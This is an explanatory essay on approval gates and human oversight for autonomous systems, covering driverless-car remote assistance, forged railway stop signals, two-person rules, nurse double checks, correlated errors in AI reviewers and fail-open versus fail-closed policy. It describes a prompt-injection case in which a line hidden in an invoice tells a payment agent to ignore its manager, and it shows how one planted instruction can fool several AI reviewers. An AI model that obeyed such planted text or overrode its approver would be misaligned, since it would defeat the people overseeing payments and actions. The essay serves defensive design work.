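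Remote staff who help a driverless car usually can't check its view independently, because their images come from the car itself. If mud covers a camera, the operator and the car lose the same view. A city traffic camera could provide another view at some junctions, but most streets don't have one. For cars, the better protection is therefore often to detect bad images. The car can timestamp each image, and the operator's screen can block an answer if the image is old or the camera is dirty.

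### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

A forged order to stop can also do damage. In Poland, staff can halt trains remotely with a *radio-stop* signal. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent the signal without authority in the north-west, delaying more than 20 connections, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reports that security officials took the incident seriously because of recent Russian attempts to destabilize Poland.

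Two days later, the authorities arrested two people in the eastern city of Białystok over unauthorized signals. One was a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. The disruptions continued on 29 August, when false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

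The stop signal apparently had no protection to break, although press reports called this hacking. The trains had no way to check who had sent it. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) counted nearly 100 stopped or delayed trains over the first weekend and reported that anyone with a simple radio seemed able to send the signal. The problem existed before that August. Zubrzycka-Wasil notes in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* that the state auditors examined disruption from unauthorized stop signals between 2020 and 2023.

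An open stop command, which anyone can send, lets a worker who sees a lorry stuck on the track stop the next train at once. If an expired key or a forgotten code blocked the command, people could die. But someone could also send an open command as a joke or as sabotage. Requiring proof of identity would prevent those false stops, along with some genuine ones.

Whether to accept that trade depends on how safe it is to stop. A stopped train is fairly well protected because the signalling system keeps other trains away, and the railway operator's spokesperson said the passengers had been in no danger. Driverless cars have no such protection. A false command that halted a whole fleet in fast lanes could repeat what happened in Wuhan, so cars need to verify who sent a stop command. For the invoice agent, the company could let any employee pause payments but only the manager resume them.

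As a middle course, railways could let anyone trigger a short stop over a small area, but let only a controller with a verified identity extend it. If an unverified stop lasted five minutes, a saboteur would have to keep transmitting to hold the trains, which would make the transmitter easier to find. But a real obstruction may last longer than five minutes, and then someone would have to reach the controller before the stop expired.

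Permission to go is different, because there is little reason to accept it from an unknown sender. Even a signed approval needs the expiry time and single-use number described earlier, or an attacker could record it and resend it the next day. May Mobility also requires digital certificates for connections to its vehicles. These checks can block honest people too. If the manager's certificate expires over a holiday, the gate has to treat a genuine approval as no answer.

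### When a thief controls the approver

Checks on the sender stop working once an attacker controls the approver's own equipment. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised this danger in its February 2026 letters to the driverless-vehicle companies. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes the warning that overseas centres may be "more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", who might then gain driver-like control of thousands of vehicles.

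How much an attacker would gain depends on what legitimate staff can do. Aurora says its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its employees nor an intruder can drive one from a distance. This is a strong safeguard against remote driving, but it doesn't prevent false advice. Intruders in a remote assistance centre could still answer every car's query about a school bus by reporting that it had no active signals, or leave all requests unanswered.

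Companies can also limit what each account can access. Waymo gives its agents access only to the tools they have passed a test to use, and enforces this through systems the agents can't reach. Tesla's operators can't choose which car to connect to, because internal software assigns them to cars. A disloyal operator who didn't also control that software could therefore harm only the assigned cars.

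For payments, the natural limit is an amount. If the manager's key can release at most $10,000 a day and the company discovers the theft of the key after three days, the loss is at most $30,000. But a limit on amounts may not be enough. In the Bybit theft, according to Trail of Bits, the wallet's settings allowed a type of operation that let the attackers alter the wallet's own program. A cap on transfer size can miss an approval that moves no money but changes the rules for moving it. The gate should refuse such changes when they come through the ordinary approval route, whoever has signed them, and the company should handle them by a separate, slower procedure.

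A delay before an irreversible effect gives people time to discover a bad approval. The company could hold each large payment for a day after the manager approves it, notify a colleague by another channel, and let either of them cancel. The delay has to be longer than the time somebody needs to notice the problem. If an accountant reviews the pending payments every evening, a 24-hour delay guarantees one review, while a two-hour delay usually gives none. Reviewers also need accurate information. At Bybit, a day's delay would have achieved little if everyone had relied on the same false screen. Long delays are also impractical for urgent decisions, such as those a car makes at a junction.

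Once the company suspects that a thief has the manager's key, it has to *replace the key*, which involves several steps:

1. The gate stops accepting the old key.
2. The company cancels any approvals signed with that key that have not yet taken effect.
3. The manager gets a new key by a route the thief does not control, such as in person.
4. Someone reviews past payments, going back to the earliest date on which the theft could have happened.

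A gate that is offline can't be notified that keys have been replaced, so keys should expire automatically, as leases do. Replacing keys is also useless against a disloyal manager, who will receive a new one. In that case, the remaining protections are a limit, a delay or another approver.

### May the machine overrule its approver?

The Austin car would have done better to ignore the person who answered it. But a machine that can overrule a bad approver can also overrule a good one, and it can't tell for certain which is which. It therefore matters a good deal whether the machine may only decline actions the approver has allowed or may also take actions the approver has refused.

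A *right to refuse* lets the machine decline an action the approver has permitted, while a *right to proceed* lets it act even when the approver has said no or has not answered.

| The approver's answer | Effect of a right to refuse | Effect of a right to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken yes | The machine may prevent the harm | None |
| A correct yes | The machine may block useful work | None |
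| A mistaken no | None | The machine may do useful work anyway |
| A correct no | None | The machine may cause the harm the approver tried to prevent |

Suppose the invoice gate has its own check, which detects half of the manager's wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of the right ones. A wrongly sent payment costs the company $5,000, and a wrongly withheld one costs $20 in late fees.

First, suppose the gate can use this check only to refuse payments, and 10 out of 1,000 approvals are wrong. The gate blocks 5 of those 10, which saves $25,000. It also blocks about 20 of the 990 good payments, but that costs only about $400, so letting the gate refuse payments is clearly worthwhile.

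The gate could also use the same check to make payments the manager has refused. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 refusals are wrong because the manager was too careful. The gate overrides 50 of these and saves $1,000 in late fees, but it also overrides 18 of the 900 correct refusals and loses $90,000. The check is as accurate as before, but the result differs because a wrong payment costs 250 times as much as a late one.

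The figures can reverse when standing still is more dangerous than moving. Suppose a car has stopped on a level crossing, a train is coming, and the remote staff refuse permission to move because their picture is frozen. The car should move, and this should be allowed through a fallback agreed on beforehand, such as "if a train is approaching, leave the crossing by the nearest clear route, then stop". The car then acts on a narrow permission that a person has already given, without needing a general right to judge its approvers.

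A machine's right to refuse orders should not extend to orders to stop, cancel or give up a permission. If it could refuse to stop, it could in effect authorize itself to proceed. A car may need a few seconds to reach the roadside before it obeys, but its designers should settle that in advance too.

Refusals can also do harm. If the manager approves the cancellation of a fraudulent payment and the gate blocks it, the thief keeps the money. If a fire officer needs a robotaxi to move and the only route crosses a solid line, a strict onboard rule could keep the car in place. Some vetoes therefore need an override, but this brings back the original problem, because a thief with the manager's phone can use any override that the manager can. It is safer to give the override to someone else, with a separate key. A few rules, such as never driving at a pedestrian the car has detected, should have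 no override. There should be few of these rules because no approver can override them when they are wrong.

For software agents, it also matters which component refuses. Suppose a thief hides a line in an invoice saying that criminals have taken over the manager's account and that the agent should ignore the manager's answers. If the model that reads the line can only refuse, the worst result is a late payment, but if it can also proceed regardless of the manager's answer, the line could cause it to send the money. Fixed rules in the gate are harder to manipulate than a model, so the binding vetoes belong there. The model can still flag concerns in the request for the manager to read.

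Outsiders can't easily judge how reliably robotaxis refuse bad advice. Waymo says it validates this in every software release, but its letter includes no results. A convincing test would give the cars deliberately wrong answers, in simulation or on a closed track, and count how many they acted on. Those answers would have to include both unsafe paths and false statements of fact, such as the "No" in Austin.

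## Does a second approver make the system safer?

If a manager can approve invoices alone, a thief who controls the manager's phone can approve a forged one. If the company also requires approval from the finance director, the thief has to compromise or deceive both people. How much harder that is depends on what the two approvers have in common.

### The nuclear two-person rule

The US military applies this idea strictly to nuclear weapons. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task, so a guard who doesn't understand the work can't serve as the second person.

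The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), later replaced by its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), set out how crews should apply the two-person rule. Commanders had to identify *no-lone zones*, where nobody could be without a qualified partner. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. Anyone who saw a wrong act had to immediately try to stop it, and also report it.

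The Air Force also restricted who could form a pair. Two people with only interim certification could not work as a team, and the guards who controlled entry to a zone could not act as partners for anyone inside. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) excludes people with access to certain secret information about how to set off a weapon without authority. Such a person could presumably do something harmful that a partner wouldn't recognize.

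Launch equipment can enforce the rule physically. In US missile silos, the crew must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

The two-person rule governs how people handle and launch nuclear weapons, but the decision to use them needs only one approver, the president. The crew can check that the order is genuine, but this isn't a second approval of the decision.

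### Coded locks and the always/never problem

Two people guarding a weapon could conspire, or an enemy could capture the site. Some weapons therefore have a *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a code from higher authority. The 2014 manual says these locks "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, so the military still needs guards and the two-person rule.

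A coded lock that stops a thief from using a weapon also stops a legitimate crew if the code doesn't arrive. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Delegating authority in advance helps meet the first requirement, while coded locks help meet the second.

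In practice, "never" means a very low probability. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, limits the chance of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. These limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it to work, so they don't cover the risk of a mistaken order.

Adding a second approver to the invoice gate usually makes it less likely that money goes to a thief (a failure of "never"), but more likely that a legitimate bill goes unpaid because nobody answers (a failure of "always"). This is a milder version of the always/never dilemma.

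### The arithmetic of independent approvers

Suppose each approver has a 0.01 probability of being compromised and a 0.95 probability of being reachable, and that all of these events are independent. Under a k-of-n rule, the thief needs to control at least k approvers, and the company needs to reach at least k. For two of three, the probability that at least two are compromised is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

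Here *p* is the probability for one approver. With *p* = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.0003. With *p* = 0.95, it gives the probability of reaching at least two approvers, about 0.993.

| Rule | Thief controls enough approvers | Company can reach enough approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.9025 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.993 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.999 |

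Requiring both of two approvers makes the theft 100 times less likely, but raises the share of requests that get stuck from 5% to almost 10%. Requiring any two of three approvers makes both theft and stuck requests less likely than with a single approver. It also makes sabotage harder than under two of two, because a thief must control two approvers to block every payment instead of just one.

Two-of-three approval takes up a third person's attention, but the extra approver need not add delay if the gate contacts all three at once. If each person is equally likely to answer at any time within an hour, approval takes 30 minutes on average with one approver and 40 when both of two must approve. With two of three it takes 30, because the gate needs only the second-fastest answer.

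The table covers compromised and absent approvers, but honest ones also make mistakes. Suppose each manager would independently approve a certain kind of forged invoice 10% of the time. If two managers both have to approve it, the probability falls to 1%. But if the gate asks five managers and accepts any two approvals, even when the other three managers reject the invoice, the forgery gets through about 8% of the time, which is hardly better than with one manager.

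The company can avoid this by holding the payment after any refusal until somebody investigates. It should also prevent the agent from collecting enough approvals by repeatedly trying new approvers. A single overcautious or hostile approver can then delay an honest invoice, but that delay is usually acceptable.

### When one fault reaches every approver

The figures in the table depend on independence, and even a small shared risk changes them greatly. Suppose a tenth of each approver's 0.01 risk comes from a cause that compromises all of them together. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each approver with a separate risk of about 0.009. For two of three, the total is roughly:

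0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

That is four times the earlier figure, and about 80% of it comes from the shared cause. Adding approvers barely helps, because the shared cause still affects all of them. Requiring three of five gives just over 0.001, about 100 times the figure in the table. The company would gain more by halving the shared risk, which would bring the two-of-three figure down to about 0.0007.

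Shared causes can also make several approvers unreachable at once. If each of three approvers is unreachable 5% of the time and a request needs two of them, it gets stuck about 0.7% of the time when their absences are independent. That rises to about 1.1% if a tenth of each person's absence comes from a common outage.

Several ordinary parts of an approval system can act as a shared cause:

| Shared part | How one fault can produce several approvals | How to separate the approvers |
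|---|---|---|
| Screen or display software | Every approver sees the same false payment, as in the Bybit theft | Separate devices that decode the payment with different software |
| Identity provider | Someone who can reset accounts signs in as both managers | Signing keys on devices that the provider can't reset |
| Supplier | A malicious update alters every approver's device | Different manufacturers, or updates on different days |
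| AI model | One hidden instruction or blind spot affects every reviewer built on the model | A person or a fixed rule that uses other evidence |

A designer can look for weaknesses in a two-approver rule by working out the fewest people or systems a thief would need to control to produce enough valid approvals. If one IT administrator can install software on both managers' phones, a thief who gains that administrator's access can produce both approvals, even though each manager has a separate phone and key. The gate should also count people instead of accounts, or a manager with two accounts could approve a payment twice.

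Nuclear warheads use a stronger kind of separation in their safety design. According to the Department of Defense, modern requirements call for two independent *stronglinks*, switches that keep electrical energy away from the firing system. One lets energy through when it receives a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon can't store. The other responds to a signal showing that the weapon is following its expected flight path. Someone who steals the first signal still lacks the second while the weapon sits in a bunker.

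An invoice gate could likewise require both a manager's approval and a delivery record from the warehouse. A thief who deceives the manager would then also have to fake a delivery, whereas a second manager might believe the same false invoice.

Approvers can fail together even if they share no equipment, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose 90% of forged invoices are clumsy and each manager misses only 2% of them. The other 10% are expert work, and each manager misses 82% of those. Overall, each manager misses 10% of forgeries. Even if the managers judge each invoice separately, about 6.8% of forgeries get past both of them, nearly all expert work, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

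### Two people and one automated aid

Experiments on cockpit automation tested whether a second person catches a machine's errors. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one in which 144 students used a flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told the crew how to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

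On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

If two people checked independently and each missed about 31% of the six unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 events. A fall from 1.85 missed events to 0.6 would probably have been detectable with 48 crews of each kind.

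The aid seems to have been a shared cause of both crew members' misses. In a separate experiment in the NASA report, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while those who relied on one missed 2.44. If both crew members wait for the same alarm and the alarm fails to sound, both can miss the event.

The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, and a second person with nothing else to do might have caught more. But approvers in an office usually have other work too, so the extra task is fairly realistic.

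Some crews saw the reminder "Verify" beside every instruction, but it had no significant effect. Training that explained how people over-rely on automation reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after standard training. It did not reduce the number of missed events, where crews had to notice that an instruction was missing, which is harder than doubting one on the screen.

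### Checking separately or confirming an answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an *independent* check, each nurse works from the original prescription without knowing the other's answer. For example, both might calculate the dose from a child's weight and then compare results. In a *primed* check, one nurse says, "I've drawn up four millilitres, can you confirm?" The colleague expects to see four millilitres and may overlook a mistake in the calculation.

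Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in 2016. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared each dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses rarely carried it out as written.

| What the nurses did when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
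|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The double checks had no measurable benefit for these doses. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so most errors were not necessarily dangerous. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

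Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. When policy left the choice to the nurse, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. The nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, and so paid more attention to the answer. They may also have differed in other ways from nurses who didn't ask, since the researchers didn't assign the checks at random.

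The Sydney data can't show whether independent checking works, because it almost never happened. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors, and only three of its studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a double check recorded as complete was not necessarily independent.

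In a randomized simulation published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in scenarios containing deliberate errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

That is a real improvement, but only about half of what we would expect if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. One nurse misses 33.7% of errors, so two would then both miss 11.4% and catch 88.6%. Some errors were probably hard for both nurses.

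People may also try less hard when they know someone else will check. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A second check did not significantly improve error detection for this group. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors when working in pairs and 63.2% when checking alone.

Software can help the manager and the finance director check the invoice independently. It can hide the manager's answer from the director until both have replied, and each of them can get the supplier's account number from a different source. A message saying "Approved by the manager, please confirm" would instead prime the director to agree. When the two disagree, the gate should record both original answers before they discuss the payment, so that neither can change their answer to match the other's without leaving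 a record.

This differs from the nuclear rule, under which two people stay together so that each can stop the other from doing something wrong. Watching each other helps guard against physical tampering by a disloyal colleague, but it can be harmful when both people are trying to judge a fact, because the second judgement then depends on the first.

### A legal requirement for two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second person for decisions based on *remote biometric identification*. This means using features such as a person's face to find out who they are, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner.

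If such a system reports a match, the organization using it may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a two-of-two rule, so an organization with only one qualified person on duty has to wait for a second.

The article exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These include some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

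A match that two people have "separately verified" may not have been checked independently. According to the act's preamble, automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, and one of the two people may be the system's operator. A log can record two names and times even if the second person copied the first. Both people may also look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested match, much as Skitka's crews shared one automated aid. An inspector could test the arrangement by inserting known false matches and counting how many pairs of verifiers confirm them.

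### An AI model as the second approver

An AI model can review a request in seconds and doesn't tire, so companies may want one as the second approver, or several in place of people. How much safety this adds depends on whether the approvers make mistakes on the same requests.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI "judges", models that had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five freely downloadable models that each used two methods of comparison. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

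*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 10 judges and a correlation *ρ* of 0.21, the formula gives about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote of ten carries only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent votes. The formula doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, two of them would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Adding a second model would therefore reduce the error rate by less than half.

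Using a second model from another company didn't help much. Strong models from different companies had almost the same error correlation as three Gemini models from Google. Hard items didn't explain the correlation, as far as Hossain and colleagues could measure difficulty. When they adjusted for how difficult the weaker models found each item, the correlation among the strong models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on another.

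Earlier work also found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

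A second approver may make the same mistakes as the first even if it is a different type of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized "decision models" that grade work against set criteria, and found that the two types' errors were correlated. It tested only two decision models, so the result might not hold for others.

The weaker models in the test by Hossain and colleagues did make different mistakes from the strong ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Suppose a company pairs a strong model that errs 8% of the time with a weak one that errs 34% of the time. Both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, fewer than with two strong models. But in another 30% of cases, the weak model would be wrong and the strong one right. If every disagreement went to the manager, the company would miss fewer errors but raise many more false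 alarms.

These tests involved judging answers and written work, not permission to move money or delete files, so the exact numbers may not carry over to approval gates. An attacker could increase the correlation by writing an invoice that fools a widely used model. If both reviewers read the same planted instruction, both may approve the payment because of it.

A person and an AI model may make a better pair, but that depends on the person. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, described earlier, the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the human testers had approved. As a second approver, it would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 143 to 943. The testers would have added far less to the reviewer, because they refused only 6 of the roughly 116 commands it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16.

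A company therefore has to test its approvers together. Suppose it plants 200 forged invoices and each of two reviewers misses 10. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same forgery about once in every two such tests. If they instead miss eight of the same forgeries in one test, the second reviewer has stopped only two of the ten that the first let through, even though it catches 95% of forgeries when tested alone.

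## Which actions should wait for approval, and what should silence mean?

After choosing its approvers, a company must decide which actions to send them and what the gate should do when nobody answers. Both decisions depend on how likely an action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and what the company loses by waiting. Rough estimates are enough to sort many actions, but the calculation changes if somebody can deliberately prevent a reply.

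### A threshold for acting on silence

Let *h* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, and *H* the loss if it is. Let *V* be the value of a good action and *S* the cost of being left blocked without an answer, such as a late fee. An agent that acts anyway gains *V* if the action is good and loses *H* if it is harmful, so on average:

value of acting = (1 − *h*)*V* − *hH*

An agent that stays blocked loses *S* in either case. Blocking is therefore better when (1 − *h*)*V* − *hH* is less than −*S*, which rearranges to:

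*h* > (*V* + *S*) / (*H* + *V*)

The numerator is the cost of blocking a good action. If *V* is $50, *S* is $20 and *H* is $1,000, the threshold is 70/1,050, or about 6.7%. If the harm would cost $100,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.07%, so the agent should stay blocked if more than about one such action in 1,400 is harmful.

Making an action reversible can raise the threshold a lot. If the company could undo the damage for $100, the threshold would be 70/150, or about 47%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts actions into three tiers based partly on reversibility. The agent runs searches and calculations freely, takes intermediate actions while notifying the user, who can undo them, and waits for approval before irreversible actions.

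Designers can disagree about what counts as reversible. The guide puts sending an email in the middle tier. Hsu and colleagues, who rank bank agents' actions in twelve classes, call messages to customers and other outsiders hard to reverse. They seem right about most business email, because a correction doesn't make the customer forget the original.

### Adding the approver

Suppose the agent can ask an approver who catches 80% of harmful actions but refuses 2% of good ones. Each request costs $2 of the approver's time, and 2% of requests get no answer. Let *h* be 1% and *H* be $1,000, with *V* and *S* as before.

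If the agent acts without asking, it gains an average of 0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $39.50 per action. When an approver answers, good actions bring in 0.99 × 0.98 × $50 = $48.51 and the harmful ones the approver misses cost 0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $2, for a net gain of $46.51. The approver answers 98% of requests and each request costs $2, so the average is about $43.60 before counting the unanswered 2%. The result for those requests depends on how the agent treats silence.

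| Policy | Average value per action |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | $39.50 |
| Ask, and block on silence | $43.20 |
| Ask, and act on silence | $44.40 |

Acting on silence is the best policy here because 1% is well below the 6.7% threshold. The calculation counts only the lost value of the action as the cost of a refusal, since the agent knows the answer and can move on. Adding a $20 charge for every refusal would lower the value of both asking policies by about 50 cents and leave the ranking unchanged.

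The same method gives a range of *h* for each policy. The last row assumes that dropping the idea costs nothing.

| Best policy | If harm costs $1,000 | If harm costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *h* below 0.4% | *h* below 0.004% |
| Ask, and act on silence | 0.4% to 6.7% | 0.004% to 0.07% |
| Ask, and block on silence | 6.7% to 19% | 0.07% to 0.23% |
| Don't do it | Above 19% | Above 0.23% |

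In the last row, even an attentive approver lets through too many harmful actions for the good ones to pay for.

With *h* at 1% and *H* at $1,000, asking is also worthwhile only if the approver catches at least 30% of harmful actions. The testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands caught 13.6%. An approver who did no better would lower the value of asking, and acting if no reply comes, to about $37.90, less than the value of not asking at all. One that caught 89%, as the automated reviewer did with the same commands, would raise it to about $45.30.

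A company therefore can't estimate *h* from how often people say yes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that developers consider automatically approving any type of action that users always approve. That is sensible if the users were reading the requests, but otherwise a perfect approval record is very little evidence of how many of the actions were harmful.

### When an attacker chooses the silence

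So far we have assumed that silence is accidental and equally likely for good and harmful requests. But a thief who can cut the link will do so when a forged invoice is awaiting approval. The *h* in the threshold must therefore be the probability of harm *given that no answer has arrived*, which can be far higher than the ordinary rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. If accidental outages leave 2% of requests unanswered, that includes 2 harmful requests and 198 good ones, so *h* is still 1%. Now suppose the thief also cuts the link for half of the harmful requests. About 51 harmful requests then go unanswered, along with the same 198 good ones, so *h* during silence is 51/249, or about 20%. This is three times the threshold, so the gate should block. Blocking becomes the better policy once the thief can cut the link for about one harmful request in eight.

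If the thief can keep the approver from answering any fraudulent request, asking for approval and acting when no answer comes is worth about $36.50 per action. The company would do better with no approver, because it would be paying to check only honest requests.

Once attackers learn that silence counts as approval, they have a reason to cause it. Records of past outages won't reveal this danger if all of those outages were accidents.

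Intruders have already exploited a sign-in check that treated silence as approval. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access*, a 2022 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes a break-in at a non-governmental organization. After gaining administrator rights on the network, the intruders stopped the software that asks for a second proof of identity from reaching its server. By default, that software let people in when the server was unreachable, so the second check stopped protecting active accounts. The intruders then reached the organization's email and stored documents.

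Blocking on silence removes this incentive but gives a saboteur who wants to stop the company's work a reason to cut the link, because the company loses $70 for every good action that is blocked. The company can limit that loss with a lease or a small offline allowance.

Failing open can still be right where wrongly approving an action does little harm. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a global outage in November 2025 after its system for detecting automated visitors received a file it couldn't read. *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's 2026 report on the repairs, says the system would now keep using its last good settings, or let visitors through unchecked if it had none. Admitting some unwanted bots for an hour harms a website much less than being offline, whereas one forged invoice can cost the whole $5,000.

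### Where averages mislead

One loss of $400,000 lowers expected value by as much as 400 losses of $1,000, but a company might survive the small losses and not the large one. An action that gains $50 and carries a 0.01% chance of losing $400,000 is worth about $10 on average, and the threshold formula would let the agent take it if the approver doesn't respond. Over 10,000 such actions, the company has a 63% chance of suffering the loss at least once. If that loss would close the business, the company wouldn't receive the later gains that make the average positive.

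Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that *h* is below 0.07%, the company would need about 4,300 past actions of the same kind without a single harmful one. Few companies have that record for their most dangerous actions, which are usually rare. Some losses also fall on other people, so a robotaxi operator that counts only its own losses will leave out the harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance.

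A fixed prohibition doesn't require these estimates. It also holds when an approver is tired or when a planted instruction makes the action look reasonable, provided the gate enforces it outside the model. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions.

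A prohibition also blocks the action in the rare case when it is right, so the company needs a separate, slower procedure for exceptions. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, broad categories stop safe actions, while very fine ones make the classification a burden to maintain.

### Four actions sorted by the rule

The figures below are illustrative. "Cost of blocking" is *V* + *S*, and *V* counts only value the company loses for good. An invoice sent tomorrow keeps most of its value, so blocking it costs only the $20 late fee.

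| Action | Loss if harmful | Cost of blocking | Threshold for *h* | What silence should mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary file | $100 | $2 | 2% | No need to ask |
| Pay the invoice | $5,000 | $20 | 0.4% | Refusal for now |
| Cross the dark junction, from behind the line | $1 million | $10 | 0.001% | Wait, then use the fallback |
| Leave the junction, when blocking it | $1 million | $1,000 | 0.1% | Use the fallback at once |
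| Delete the only copy of a database | $10 million | $100 | 0.001% | Nothing, because the gate forbids it |

**Reading a file.** Asking for approval would cost $2 of the approver's time, as much as the company would lose if the file went unread, so asking isn't worthwhile. That changes if the file holds salaries or passwords and the agent can also send messages. Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that can only read less risky, other things being equal, than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, but they note that sensitive data can raise its risk considerably. The company can often let the agent read freely and require approval for sending.

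The agent should wait for approval before paying the invoice if more than one such invoice in 250 is forged. It should wait even if forgeries are rarer, because a thief can choose a time when the approver won't answer, and waiting until tomorrow does little harm. If the approver is silent, the gate should keep the payment blocked and try another approver.

**Crossing the dark junction.** Here *h* is probably higher than the average for the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed during the blackout, because the car asks only at junctions where it is unsure. Waiting does little harm at first while the car is behind the line. Once the car obstructs the junction, the threshold is 100 times higher, and leaving by a clear route may be safer than staying.

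If an approver misses 20% of harmful deletions, letting an agent delete the only copy of some data would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 20,000 such deletions were harmful, and nobody is likely to know whether that is true. The agent should instead make a second copy, wait for someone to confirm that it can be restored, and then ask to delete the original. Recovering from a mistaken approval would then take a few hours of restoration.

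### Causing the failures on purpose

An approval system may run for months without an outage, so its owner can't learn from ordinary use what it does during one. Engineers instead use *fault injection*, which means causing a failure deliberately and watching the result. For the invoice agent, a basic set of tests would look like this:

| Deliberate fault | Correct result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
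| Cut the link before the request, before the answer and after the payment | No unapproved payment, and never two payments | Payments at the bank, time to detect the fault, time to recover |
| Deliver the manager's yes after it has expired | The gate refuses it and asks again | Expired approvals that the gate accepted |
| Send hundreds of requests at once | Urgent requests still get a proper review | Longest wait, time spent per request, share of bad requests caught |
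| Return a valid approval for a payment with the wrong account | The gate's own checks stop it | Wrong approvals that led to a payment |
| Slip a harmless bad invoice in among the real ones | The manager refuses it | Share caught, and how it changes during the day |

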